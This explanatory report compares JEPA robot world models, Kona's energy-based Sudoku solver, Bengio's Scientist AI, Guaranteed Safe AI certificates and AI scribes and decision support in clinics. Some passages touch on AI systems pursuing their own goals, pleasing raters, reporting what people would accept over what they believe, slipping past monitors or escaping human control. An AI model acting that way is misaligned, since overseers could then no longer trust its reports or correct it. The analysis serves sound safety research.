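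The experiment gives some support to LeCun's view of pixels. The researchers also planned with Cosmos, an Nvidia model that generates video. It took four minutes to choose each movement and failed every pick-and-place attempt. However, they gave Cosmos only a tenth as many samples per round, and they knew of no earlier attempt to control a robot with it.

In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained predictors of up to 8 billion parameters on 15,022 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. They removed the extra photographs and gave a real arm only one, showing the final result. The largest model grasped the object in 67% of attempts and lifted it in 50%, but completed pick-and-place in only 27%.

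For reference, the researchers ran π0.5, which turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. It succeeded at 53% of the pick-and-place attempts but only 5% of the grasps and none of the lifts. They suspect that the word "lift" was rare in its training data. They caution against a direct comparison, because the two systems received their goals in different forms and π0.5 had extra training on data from this type of robot.

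RoboJEPA's prediction error also fell in a regular way as the researchers spent more computation C on training:

error = E₀ + A × C^(α − γ ln C)

Zholus and colleagues fitted the constants to models of up to 2 billion parameters, and the formula closely predicted the errors of the models with 4 and 8 billion. Models consistently learned to move the arm first, then to hold an object while moving, then to go around an obstacle and finally to push something towards a target. A developer could use such a formula to estimate how much computation a task requires. But adding computation cannot reduce the error below E₀, and the largest models were already close to it. The researchers conclude that further progress will probably need more varied data.

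### What AMI Labs has shown

Both systems come from Meta, where LeCun worked until late 2025. Investors valued his new company, AMI Labs, at $3.5 billion before it had a product or a research result, according to LeMagIT's *Modèles monde*. AMI Labs' chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, says in Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* that the project starts with fundamental research. The company plans to release open-source code.

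In September 2026, AMI co-founder Michael Rabbat said the company was still in a research phase and had no plans to announce products or dates, according to Cadena 3's *Las empresas de modelos mundiales mantienen secretos sobre sus innovaciones tecnológicas*. French Tech Journal's page about AMI features LeWorldModel, a small JEPA with about 15 million parameters. LeCun is one of the model's authors, but the others the page mentions work with Mila, a research institute in Montreal, and Meta, so it is not clear that the model is AMI's own work.

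Gamble lists AMI's target areas as industrial process control, automation, wearable devices, robotics and healthcare, where its first partner is Nabla, which makes software for doctors. None of the robot results above come from tests of AMI's technology in a factory or a hospital.

### Scoring a whole Sudoku

The robot planner uses an energy to compare movements. A program can solve a puzzle in a similar way, by scoring a complete answer, finding what is wrong with it and revising it. One example is a four-by-four Sudoku, in which each row, column and two-by-two corner box must contain the digits 1 to 4. This puzzle supplies the top and bottom rows, which leaves only one solution.

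Let the energy be the number of missing digits, added up over all the rows, columns and boxes.

| | First attempt | Second attempt | Solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 (given) | 1 2 3 4 | 1 2 3 4 | 1 2 3 4 |
| Row 2 | 3 4 1 2 | 2 1 4 3 | 3 4 1 2 |
| Row 3 | 2 1 **2** 3 | 3 4 1 2 | 2 1 4 3 |
| Row 4 (given) | 4 3 2 1 | 4 3 2 1 | 4 3 2 1 |
| Energy | 3 | 8 | 0 |

In the first attempt, the third row, the third column and the bottom right box each lack a 4. They share only one cell, the bold 2. Changing it to a 4 brings the energy to zero and solves the puzzle.

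The second attempt is harder to repair. Every row and column is correct, but each box lacks two digits. Changing any one cell spoils a row and a column and supplies at most one missing digit to a box, so the energy always rises. A program that changes one cell at a time, and only when doing so lowers the energy, would be stuck here, even though swapping the two middle rows solves the puzzle. So a program that can recognise a good answer may still fail to find one.

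This energy is computed from known rules and is zero for valid grids and positive for all others, so it can act as a sound verifier. A learned energy is a trained network's estimate of that score, and it may be low for an invalid grid. This hardly matters for Sudoku, because a few lines of code can check the answer, but nobody has a complete set of rules for checking the network's estimate when a robot is folding a shirt.

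### Kona's Sudoku test

Logical Intelligence, the start-up led by Eve Bodnia, sells the best-known version of this approach. According to the company's *What Sudoku Reveals About AI Reasoning Architectures* (2026), its model Kona produces a whole Sudoku grid, scores it and revises the faulty parts. Because Kona represents its answer with continuous numbers instead of digits, it can use the gradient, which shows how small changes to those numbers would raise or lower the energy. A count of missing digits gives no such guidance because it changes only in whole steps.

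Logical Intelligence claims in *Energy-Based Models for Reasoning, LLMs for the Interface* (2026) that Kona's learned energy function can score unfinished reasoning as well as complete answers, and so show which step broke a constraint. That would be valuable in a long plan, where it is hard to tell what went wrong from a single evaluation at the end.

The company put Kona on a public website beside five language models from late 2025, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. After about a week, it reported that Kona had solved 96.2% of the hard Sudokus, in 313 milliseconds on average. The language models together had solved 2%, and the best of them, GPT-5.2, had solved 6.9%. Computing had cost about $4 for the puzzles Kona solved and about $11,000 for the language models' attempts.

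The language models were not allowed to run code, and Kona could not run it either. Logical Intelligence's *KONA 1.0 EBM*, the page that hosts the test, describes using a brute-force search in Python as cheating. But the company had trained Kona to solve Sudoku, while it used the language models without any special training for it.

The Sudoku comparison tests both reasoning architecture and experience with Sudoku, although Logical Intelligence says it tests only architecture. The company says Kona learned the puzzles' constraints without seeing solved puzzles, but it gave the language models no such practice. A better test of the architecture would be to train a transformer and an energy-based model of similar size on the same puzzles. GPT-5.2's success rate of 6.9% is poor, but it shows that a model can solve some hard Sudokus while generating one token at a time. That is hard to reconcile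 with the company's statement that language models have an "inherent structural limitation".

Banning code makes sense in a test of unaided reasoning, but an engineer choosing a system would want to know how well each one works with its usual tools. In an informal test described in Joshua8 AI's *Sudoku Night*, Claude Code wrote a Sudoku solver in 15 seconds, and the solver ran in less than a tenth of a second. It used backtracking, filling in cells until a contradiction appeared and then undoing the last choice. Given enough time, a correct backtracking program solves every solvable puzzle.

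Language models can use solvers for other puzzles too. In *Logic.py*, Kesseli and colleagues had a language model translate logic puzzles into formal constraints, which a conventional program then solved. The combination answered more than 90% correctly, 65 percentage points above the baseline, Llama 3.1 70B.

Logical Intelligence, which sells Kona, reports that it failed on 3.8% of the puzzles in the company's own test, although the slogan in *Kona 1.0* is "Certainty, Not Probability". Anyone can enter a puzzle on the website and check the solution, but doing so does not show how Kona works or how it would perform on an industrial problem. In January 2026, the company announced pilots in energy, advanced manufacturing and semiconductors, without naming partners or giving results.

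Logical Intelligence also sells Aleph, an agent that coordinates language models, Kona and other tools to produce proofs that a computer can check. The company reports a near-perfect score for Aleph on PutnamBench, a set of hard mathematics problems that require formal proofs. A proof checker verifies Aleph's proofs, so the score is not evidence that Kona's learned energy is reliable. LeCun chairs the company's research board, so he has an interest in this approach as well as in AMI's.

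### Whether a different objective makes a system reliable

Even if LeCun and Bodnia are right about the weaknesses of next-token prediction, a system does not become reliable just by predicting something else.

V-JEPA 2 and RoboJEPA also predict one step at a time. To look several steps ahead, they use each prediction as the starting point for the next, so LeCun's argument about compounding errors applies to them too. Assran and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy falls as the sequence gets longer. Zholus and colleagues reduced the problem by training the predictor on its own output. When they trained it to look only two steps ahead, larger models were often no better than smaller ones at getting around an obstacle. When they trained it on ten steps, performance improved much more steadily as computation increased.

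In the robot planner, a low energy means only that the model predicts a final scene resembling the goal photograph. The arm may still hit something on the way. *Traj-LeWM* (2026) changes the energy to account for the path as well as the destination. On a real arm with goals only 1.5 seconds away, the new version reached 14 of 20 without a collision, compared with 10 for the original LeWorldModel. The paper describes this evidence as preliminary, since 20 tasks are too few to show which version is better.

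Searching for the lowest energy can make the model's mistakes more harmful. The V-JEPA 2 planner scores 8,000 movements before it chooses one. If one in 1,000 were a bad movement that the model wrongly rated as excellent, there would be about eight among the candidates, and the planner would favor them over movements it rated accurately. Taking a new picture after each movement lets the robot correct small mistakes, but not undo damage such as a knocked-over glass.

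The encoder may also discard information the task requires. In *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out that learning to predict encodings does not by itself encourage an encoder to keep the information a robot needs. They added training that ties the encodings to the robot's position and motion, and their model then succeeded in 87% to 100% of attempts on three standard tasks.

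*Slot-JEPA* (2026) found that representing a scene as separate objects greatly improved planning for a robot arm. Planning with V-JEPA 2.1, a newer version of V-JEPA 2, succeeded in 35.2% of the tasks overall and none of those that involved placing an object. The object-based system succeeded in 86.1% overall and 76.7% of the placing tasks. Replacing only V-JEPA 2.1's predictor raised its overall success rate to 58.3%, so the predictor was also a weakness. Gains this large suggest that researchers are still working out the basic design of these models.

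Unfamiliar conditions remain a problem. In *Fast-JEPA*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) report an average success rate of 96.5% on four standard tasks but 73.8% on a new benchmark in which conditions differ from those in training. The tasks are not identical, so the drop may have other causes too. Still, a plant manager would want to know the lower figure, because accidents often begin with unexpected conditions.

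Energy-based models and language models also differ less than their makers suggest. As explained earlier, an energy over complete answers defines their probabilities, and a language model's probabilities can serve as an energy. In principle, a language model could therefore reproduce an energy-based model's probabilities one token at a time. If the energy-based model gave every invalid Sudoku grid zero probability, the language model would fill in the puzzle cell by cell without making a mistake.

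For the first empty cell of the small puzzle above, the model would have to give the digit 3 a probability of 1. That is easy in a four-by-four grid, but in a hard puzzle, finding the right probability for the first cell could take as much computation as solving the whole grid. The equivalence does not show whether a real network could learn to do this, or whether revising whole answers would take less computation.

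### Plants, grids and robots

The case for new foundations is much stronger for physical systems than for essays or legal memos. A chemical plant produces a stream of temperature, pressure and flow measurements that show what each action did. Like the vancomycin software, a predictor trained on this data has the advantage of learning from measurements instead of text. Feedback can also arrive within seconds, so a controller can predict, act, measure the result and plan again before a small error grows.

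Engineers already know that this works when the model is good. Model predictive control, which chemical plants have used for decades, follows the same cycle as the robot planner, usually with equations that engineers derive or fit to plant measurements. LeCun proposes learning models of systems that are too complicated for such equations. His examples in Gamble's interview include a turbojet engine, a manufacturing plant and a human cell.

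A language model would be an odd choice to run these systems second by second, because the controller needs fast and precise numerical predictions. The language model could still set a goal or explain an alarm. LeCun expects language to serve as an interface to such systems, and he grants that language models work well for mathematics and code.

Many physical limits are also known exactly and can be added to the search as rules. Suppose a town needs 100 megawatts. Station A produces electricity for $20 per megawatt-hour and station B for $50, but the line from A can carry only 60 megawatts. The cheapest safe plan takes 60 megawatts from A and 40 from B and costs $3,200 an hour.

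A developer could instead put the limit into the energy, as a penalty of $10 an hour for each megawatt above 60. Taking all 100 megawatts from A would then score 2,000 + 400 = 2,400. This is lower than 3,200, so the planner would overload the line. Any penalty above $30 would prevent this, because B's electricity costs $30 more than A's. A hard limit is safer, since the planner then excludes any plan that breaks it, whatever the prices are.

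The safest design for a plant or grid would therefore use a learned model to predict what the equations miss, such as the effects of wear, and keep the known limits as hard rules. The system could still violate a limit if the model made a wrong prediction, for example by underestimating how fast a tank heats up. Handling that case would require the runtime monitor and verified fallback described earlier, which would work equally well around any other kind of controller.

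Robots in homes and warehouses need learned models more, because nobody can write equations for every object they might handle. Gamble argues that world models are also more practical than systems that copy recorded movements, because knowledge of how objects fall and slide applies to any robot, while a copied movement may suit only one type of arm. RoboJEPA's training on 12 kinds of robot is a step toward a model that works across robots. But the lack of equations also makes guarantees harder, since engineers often cannot state exactly what the robot must avoid.

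Some robot researchers are combining the two strategies. In *World Action Planner* (2026), a vision-language model makes plans, and a world model predicts how each would turn out. The world model was trained in simulation, then adapted to the real robot's surroundings using only ten of the robot's failed attempts. It then correctly predicted a successful placement of a kind not seen in those attempts.

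## Models trained to estimate truth and systems designed for proof of safety

A model trained on video can learn how objects fall and slide, but it can't judge whether a claim in a medical article is true. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner at the University of Montreal, wants to train a system to do that. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a "Scientist AI" that generates theories to explain its data and uses them to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025 to develop it, with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*

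Bengio mainly worries that AI systems will pursue goals of their own, either because they imitate human drives or because they learn to please the people who rate their answers. The design he proposes in response might also reduce false statements, since it trains models for truth rather than plausibility.

### A popular claim that is probably false

In trials where parents did not know which children had eaten sugar, researchers generally found that it had no effect on hyperactivity. But many parents believe that sugar makes children hyperactive, and many articles repeat the claim. A language model trained on those articles will assign the claim a high probability as text.

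In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) require a step called contextualisation before a Scientist AI learns from its data. This step sorts every record into one of two kinds. Measurements, the outputs of computations and proven statements count as facts. Everything else becomes a record that someone said something, with the source and date. For example, an article would become "a parenting magazine stated in 2019 that sugar makes children hyperactive", which is true even if the magazine was wrong.

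The system then treats the claim itself as an unknown and compares explanations for the records. One explanation is that sugar causes hyperactivity. Another is that children eat sugar at parties, where they would be excited anyway, and writers repeat what parents tell them. With invented numbers, the comparison could look like this:

| | Sugar is the cause | Parties are the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Probability at the start | 50% | 50% |
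| Chance that many articles blame sugar | 90% | 60% |
| Chance that the trials find no effect | 5% | 90% |
| Product of the three | 0.0225 | 0.27 |
| Probability after the evidence | 8% | 92% |

The last row shows each product divided by the sum of the products. The system could then report that a parenting magazine is likely to blame sugar, but that sugar has only an 8% chance of being the cause.

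The result depends on the system recognising that the articles share a source. In the table, they count once and favour sugar by 90 to 60. If the system counted ten articles as ten independent pieces of evidence, each favouring sugar by the same ratio, the probability that sugar is the cause would rise to 76%.

A current chatbot may also answer this question correctly, because plenty of text debunks the claim. Scientist AI would have a bigger advantage with false claims that few people have challenged in writing, if its data contained other evidence against them.

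### The Predictor and the Explainer

The design has two learned parts. The Predictor gives the probability that a statement is true in a given context. The Explainer suggests other statements that might bear on the answer, and the Predictor estimates how likely each of those is. The system can answer a question directly or average over the suggestions z:

P(claim) = sum of P(z) × P(claim | z)

For example, the Explainer might output the explanation that parents see hyperactivity after sugar because they expect it. If this explanation has an 80% probability of being true, and the claim about sugar has a probability of 5% if the explanation is true and 20% if it is false, the claim's average probability is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 8%.

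The direct answer and the average should match, and training penalises the system when its probabilities are inconsistent. This check needs no answer key, although two matching answers can both be wrong. Language models don't reliably pass even easier checks. *Latent Coherence* (2026) cites earlier findings that their probabilities violate basic rules, such as the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its opposite must add to 100%.

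The model is trained to estimate the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from the starting assumptions and all the recorded evidence. If someone's birthday were missing from the data, the model would give every date a low probability, and the user could see from this that it doesn't have the answer.

Training also uses a fixed set of records and never rewards the Predictor for what happens after people read its answers. Suppose a system forecasts that a bank will fail, and the forecast starts a run on the bank. If training rewarded forecasts that came true, the system could learn to issue alarming ones. In LawZero's design, a separate program looks for a forecast that stays accurate once people have seen it. If publishing a probability q made the true probability 0.1 + 0.5q, that forecast would be 20%, because 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2. The program can also withhold an answer if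 the Predictor estimates that releasing it would add too much risk of a specified harm.

### What LawZero has proved and built

The 2026 paper proves an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would raise the odds of a specified harm beyond a set limit despite these safeguards:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same training error, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers should be small but concede that nobody can compute either one directly in practice.

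They illustrate the argument with a Predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's replies. To seriously harm 100 users, it might have to misjudge 100 replies to each of them. If 1% of Predictors made any given mistake and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem does not assume independence, which would be a poor assumption here because a Predictor that had wrongly learned that flattery is harmless could make all 10,000 mistakes for that same reason.

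The theorem also doesn't cover harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. A wrong vancomycin dose would usually be a mistake of that kind, so the system could give wrong doses often even if the theorem's limit were very small.

The proposal is still far from a product. The paper sets out what contextualisation must achieve but gives no algorithm for it and leaves tests of the main assumptions to future work. Some of LawZero's experiments concern existing language models instead, including one on its list of papers that studies whether models can recognise a kind of interference developers use during training. Results from a working Scientist AI are hard to find, so outsiders cannot yet judge whether it would be more accurate than a language model.

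LawZero is gaining the means to run such tests. In July 2026, it announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources, which LawZero needs to train and evaluate core components at scale (LawZero, 2026). Canada has committed 150 million Canadian dollars to the project and Germany 100 million euros, according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec*.

### Learning about truth with few labels

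Few records other than measurements, computations and proofs are reliably labelled true or false. LawZero's approach is to teach the system about truth indirectly. When a record states that someone made a claim, the Explainer must include the truth of that claim among the possible explanations, and the Predictor must give it a probability. Training then favours estimates that help explain many records. For instance, if sugar did cause hyperactivity, evidence of this should appear in trials and school records as well as in magazines.

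But the system might learn the wrong meaning of "true". It could treat "this is true" as "most experts would say this", since the two agree in almost every record. They differ where experts are mistaken, which is where an independent estimate would be most valuable. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar failure, in which a system gives answers that people would judge true instead of reporting what it believes. Ward also worked on LawZero's paper.

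Bengio and colleagues reply that a wrong meaning would fit the evidence less well, because it would have to account for measurements, contradictions and translations as well as opinions. They propose testing this by asking the system about the same claim both as a fact and as something a person said. The reply is convincing for subjects with plenty of measurements but weaker for the meaning of a contract, where nearly all the evidence is what people have said. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they have only partly solved the problem.

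### Probabilities nobody can compute exactly

Computing an exact posterior is usually infeasible. Even 300 true-or-false statements have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A Scientist AI would therefore use a neural network to approximate the posterior, and its Explainer would select a few statements that matter.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, with enough training, the Predictor will almost never give a statement a high probability that the exact posterior does not support. For example, it would almost never give a statement more than 95% when the posterior is below 90%. But the proof assumes that the Predictor's answers converge on the posterior for the questions people ask, and a sceptic would mostly doubt that assumption. The proof also doesn't bound the error for a given amount of computing power. For real systems, they recommend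 safety margins and abstaining when the approximation may be poor.

Even an exact posterior can be wrong if the data are incomplete. If every trial of a drug had excluded patients with failing kidneys, more computing power would not reveal how the drug affects them. A good posterior would show wide uncertainty, and a doctor would still need some other basis for choosing a dose.

### A dose that comes with a certificate

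*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which Bengio also co-authored, calls for stronger assurance than an honest estimate. It proposes that AI systems used where failure is dangerous should come with a quantitative guarantee, as bridges and aircraft do, because testing can miss serious faults. For instance, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release.

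The guarantee comes from three parts. The world model describes how the system's actions affect the world. In the model for the vancomycin patient, exposure over 24 hours equals the daily dose divided by clearance, and the patient's clearance is between 1.8 and 2.4 litres an hour. The safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, in this case an exposure between 400 and 600. The verifier checks whether a proposed dose meets the specification for every clearance the world model allows.

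Suppose the system proposes 1,000 milligrams a day. Exposure falls steadily as clearance rises, so the verifier needs to check only the two ends of the range:

1,000 ÷ 1.8 ≈ 556

1,000 ÷ 2.4 ≈ 417

Both results are acceptable, and this short calculation is the certificate. A pharmacist can check it without knowing how the system chose the dose. In harder cases, the certificate could be a long formal proof that a proof checker confirms.

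### What the certificate guarantees

The certificate proves that if the world model is correct, the dose will keep this patient's exposure between 400 and 600. If her clearance is really 1.5, her exposure will be 667, and she will have received too much of the drug even though the certificate is still valid.

For the guarantee to hold in practice, four things must be true:

- The world model allows for what actually happens, including every effect that matters to the specification.
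- The specification describes what people need. An exposure of 500 is no help to a patient who is allergic to vancomycin.
- The verifier is sound.
- The equipment works as the model describes. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their hardware.

Developers can also state the guarantee as a probability. If the world model has at most a 1% chance of failing on each day of treatment, given that it has not failed before, then a plan proved safe under the model will be safe for 14 days with a probability of at least 0.99¹⁴, or about 87%. A proof that covers a long period therefore needs a very accurate model. LeCun used the same arithmetic to argue against language models.

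Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building each part by how much safety they would provide. The table shows three levels from each of their scales.

| Part | Weak | Stronger | Strongest shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Learned simulator nobody can inspect | Causal model that experts have fully audited | Model proved consistent with the laws of physics |
| Specification | Judges' intuitions | Handwritten rules for a few properties | Everything people might want in every context |
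| Verifier | Improvised tests | Testing with a known limit on what remains uncovered | Proof short enough for people to read |

A world model that learns joint embeddings from video, as LeCun proposes, would probably fall in the first column. Better predictions of what a robot will do are useful, but an expert can't audit the model's learned numbers the way she can audit a dosing equation. A strong verifier wouldn't make up for this, since its proof would rest on a model that nobody could check.

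### When the world is too complicated to model

Vancomycin dosing is an easy example because researchers have studied the drug for decades and one equation covers the main effect. Most of medicine isn't like this. For a system that diagnoses diseases and recommends treatment, Dalrymple and colleagues describe a world model that covers environmental factors and the human body, with all the complexities of physiology and disease. Nobody has such a model. Their specification, precise diagnoses and effective treatment, states the goal in words but not in a form a verifier could check.

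They reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so that a less reliable model produces a weaker guarantee. But with too much uncertainty there may be nothing left to guarantee. To keep exposure between 400 and 600, a dose must satisfy both

dose ÷ lowest clearance ≤ 600

dose ÷ highest clearance ≥ 400

No dose can do this if the highest possible clearance is more than 1.5 times the lowest. If a patient's clearance could be anywhere from 1 to 4 litres an hour, the verifier will reject every dose, even though the patient still needs an antibiotic. A blood test could narrow the range enough for a proof, but many medical questions have no such test.

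People's behaviour is even harder to predict, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing for a range of possible behaviour. A world model could assume that a nurse might start an infusion up to two hours late, and the verifier would check every possible delay. This works when the range is narrow. A model of an economy that allowed for everything people might do would rule out very few outcomes, so few useful plans would pass verification.

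They also reply that an AI system able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans would itself need an accurate model of the world, so such models must be possible. That may be true of a system trying to escape human control. But a chatbot can recommend a fatal dose without modelling anything accurately, so the argument doesn't apply to ordinary errors.

They also point out that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This seems right. A hospital that relies on past tests of a chatbot also assumes that future patients will resemble the test cases, but it may never have written that down. If the assumption about clearance is explicit, a pharmacist can question it, and the hospital can monitor blood tests for signs that it doesn't hold.

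### ARIA's change of plan

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is *Safeguarded AI*, a programme that David Dalrymple initially led at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA's page on the programme describes a £59 million effort to develop safety standards for transformational AI. The original plan included £18 million for a non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning for a general-purpose workflow in which a "gatekeeper" would check an AI system's proposals against a world model and a specification before allowing them.

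ARIA has since cancelled that part, and gave two reasons in its new thesis of May 2026. AI had progressed faster than expected, so ARIA moved the £18 million into tools for writing models and proofs. Timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had also become less likely, so the programme turned to making society more resilient, for instance by securing important software.

In its current description of the programme, ARIA promises quantitative guarantees for code, control systems and models that AI produces. It lists secure software and hardware, energy grid balancing, supply chain management and clinical trial design as possible areas. The agency opened a call for cybersecurity proposals on 20 May 2026. ARIA (2025) explains that feedback comes much faster in information technology than elsewhere, and cites HACMS, an earlier US military research programme, as proof that formal verification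 can make software meaningfully more secure.

The programme now starts with the area where the world model is simplest. To verify a translation from one programming language to another, engineers mainly need to define the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do, without having to model the human body. ARIA's stated reasons for the change concern timing and politics, so the change does not show that guarantees for medicine or society are impossible.

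### Language models inside both designs

Neither proposal requires developers to give up language models. Dalrymple and colleagues allow the system that proposes an action to work in any way, because the safety argument depends on the other parts. In their example of translating code, language models such as GPT-4 and Claude write the new program. The researchers also suggest using language models to write parts of the world model, draft specifications and search for proofs. Experts would still have to audit the world model and the specification.

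This makes Guaranteed Safe AI largely a demanding form of scaffolding. The certificate for the 1,000-milligram dose would be just as strong whether a language model or a pharmacist had suggested it.

Scientist AI departs further from current models, but mainly in its data and training objective. Bengio and colleagues expect it to work with the same architectures as language models, and argue that it could in principle reproduce those models' next-word predictions. When LawZero launched, Bengio said it would use open-source models to train its system, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. The 2026 paper states that the Predictor should not start from a pretrained language model, but it suggests experiments that retrain one on contextualised data. These could show fairly cheaply whether the new objective improves accuracy.

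A main planned use of Scientist AI is checking the actions of other AI agents, many of which run on language models. In that role it would add a check around those agents without replacing them, even if its own core were new. Bengio told The Guardian that such a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. Even then, it could share the agent's blind spots if both had learned from much of the same text.

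## Clinical medicine, where both strategies are proposed

Doctors already use language models to draft notes and check decisions. Companies that want AI to handle parts of patient care by itself argue that this will require a different kind of model. But clinical tasks vary widely. Some errors are visible at once, while others may never be discovered.

### What a verifier could check

| Task | What a verifier could compare the output with | When the truth becomes known |
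|---|---|---|
| Transcribing a visit | A recording of the conversation | At once |
| Finding a guideline | The published guideline | At once, except whether it suits this patient |
| Calculating a dose | The equation and the patient's data | At once for the arithmetic, after a blood test for the effect |
| Diagnosing | Test results or a specialist's opinion | Hours to years later, sometimes never |
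| Planning treatment over months | Guidelines for single steps, nothing for the whole plan | Months later, and only for the treatment given |

Searching for a clinical guideline has the same weakness as legal research, since a passage can be real but out of date or meant for a different case. Diagnosis is hard to check even afterwards. Most people with a fever recover whatever the diagnosis, so recovery is weak evidence that the diagnosis was right. Long treatment plans are even harder to check, because nobody sees how the same patient would have done on another plan.

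*For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, points out that a transcript only has to be faithful to what people said, while a clinical record, such as a visit note, requires judgment about what matters and what the writer can safely omit. A program can compare a transcript with the recording word by word, but it can't as easily tell that a note should have mentioned the patient's weight loss.

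### Errors in AI-written notes

An AI scribe listens to a visit and drafts the note for the doctor to correct and sign. In July and August 2024, 31 doctors at the University of California, Davis, used one for 7,545 notes. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, report how these doctors graded 356 of the drafts:

- 18% left out something the doctor would have included.
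- 11.5% contained something nobody had said.
- 9.3% misused or misattributed something that someone had said.

Nineteen drafts, or 5.3%, contained an error that could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected. One told a patient to start taking aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan, and another recorded diabetes in a patient who did not have it. If the graded drafts were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 contained an error this serious.

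The doctors had volunteered for the pilot and graded notes of their own visits, so they may have overlooked some errors. Of the 960 notes with editing data, they left 14.9% unchanged, but that does not prove carelessness, because 68% of the graded drafts had no faults.

*Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a scribe that recorded the stomach drug pantoprazole as "plantenzorg", Dutch for plant care. A check against a list of drug names would catch that error, but it would miss one that substitutes another real drug. In simulated medication histories, the scribe in *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* got 46 of 2,160 data points wrong. For example, it recorded a combination of dutasteride and tamsulosin as solifenacin and tamsulosin. Catching that error would take a comparison with the pharmacy's record or the label on the box.

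*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a randomised trial in which 238 doctors received Microsoft's DAX Copilot, Nabla's scribe, or no scribe. Nabla's scribe cut the time doctors spent writing notes by 9.5% relative to the doctors without one, while Microsoft's made no significant difference to that time. Doctors reported that both scribes made clinically significant mistakes "occasionally", and the trial recorded one mild adverse event.

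In a US Veterans Health Administration study, 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five standardised visits (UW Medicine, 2026). Raters who did not know who had written each note scored the AI notes lower, with a largest gap of 23 points on a 50-point scale, according to epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026). The recordings included accents, background noise and people wearing masks, according to NEJM Clinician. Clinicians in a study may write more carefully than they do at the end of a long day.

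### From written cases to patients

Researchers measure diagnostic help by scores on written cases, experts' ratings of real care, and patient outcomes. Good results on one measure may not carry over to another.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* reports a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Doctors who could consult a language model scored 76%, and those with only conventional resources scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yet the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*.

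The largest body of evidence from real care comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and an internship instead of a medical degree. In 2019 and 2020, Penda added decision trees to its electronic records to remind staff of national guidelines. Within a year, adherence rose from 40% to over 90%, helped by other improvements Penda made at the same time. But the trees covered only some common conditions.

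Penda's later tool, AI Consult, handles any kind of visit. When a clinician finishes typing in a field such as the diagnosis, the software sends the notes so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o, along with a summary of the guidelines and some examples. The model returns a green, yellow or red rating with reasons. The clinician must acknowledge a red alert but can still ignore the advice. The language model therefore checks decisions that the clinician proposes. If it misses a mistake, the patient is no worse off than without the tool, unless having the tool has made the clinician less careful.

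*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on 39,849 visits at Penda, which had randomly given half its clinicians access to the tool. A panel of 108 doctors rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. That is about one diagnostic error avoided for every 18 visits, which implies that roughly a third of visits without the tool had one.

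Those ratings are based on what clinicians wrote down, so a tool that prompts them to write fuller notes could improve the ratings more than the care. Among patients who answered a follow-up call, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI paid for the study, and several of the researchers worked there or at Penda. When GPT-4.1 graded visits in place of the doctors, the measured benefit was larger, with 22% fewer treatment errors. GPT-4.1 may have rated some notes more highly because a related model had influenced them.

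A later trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, used patient outcomes as its main measure. It randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Experts then judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

| | With AI Consult | Without |
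|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Deaths or hospital admissions | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics, with one clinic supplying 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of the others. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, the researchers estimated that the tool lowered the odds of failure by 23%. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase, so the trial did not show a benefit. In absolute terms, the plausible range is from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, which makes a large benefit unlikely.

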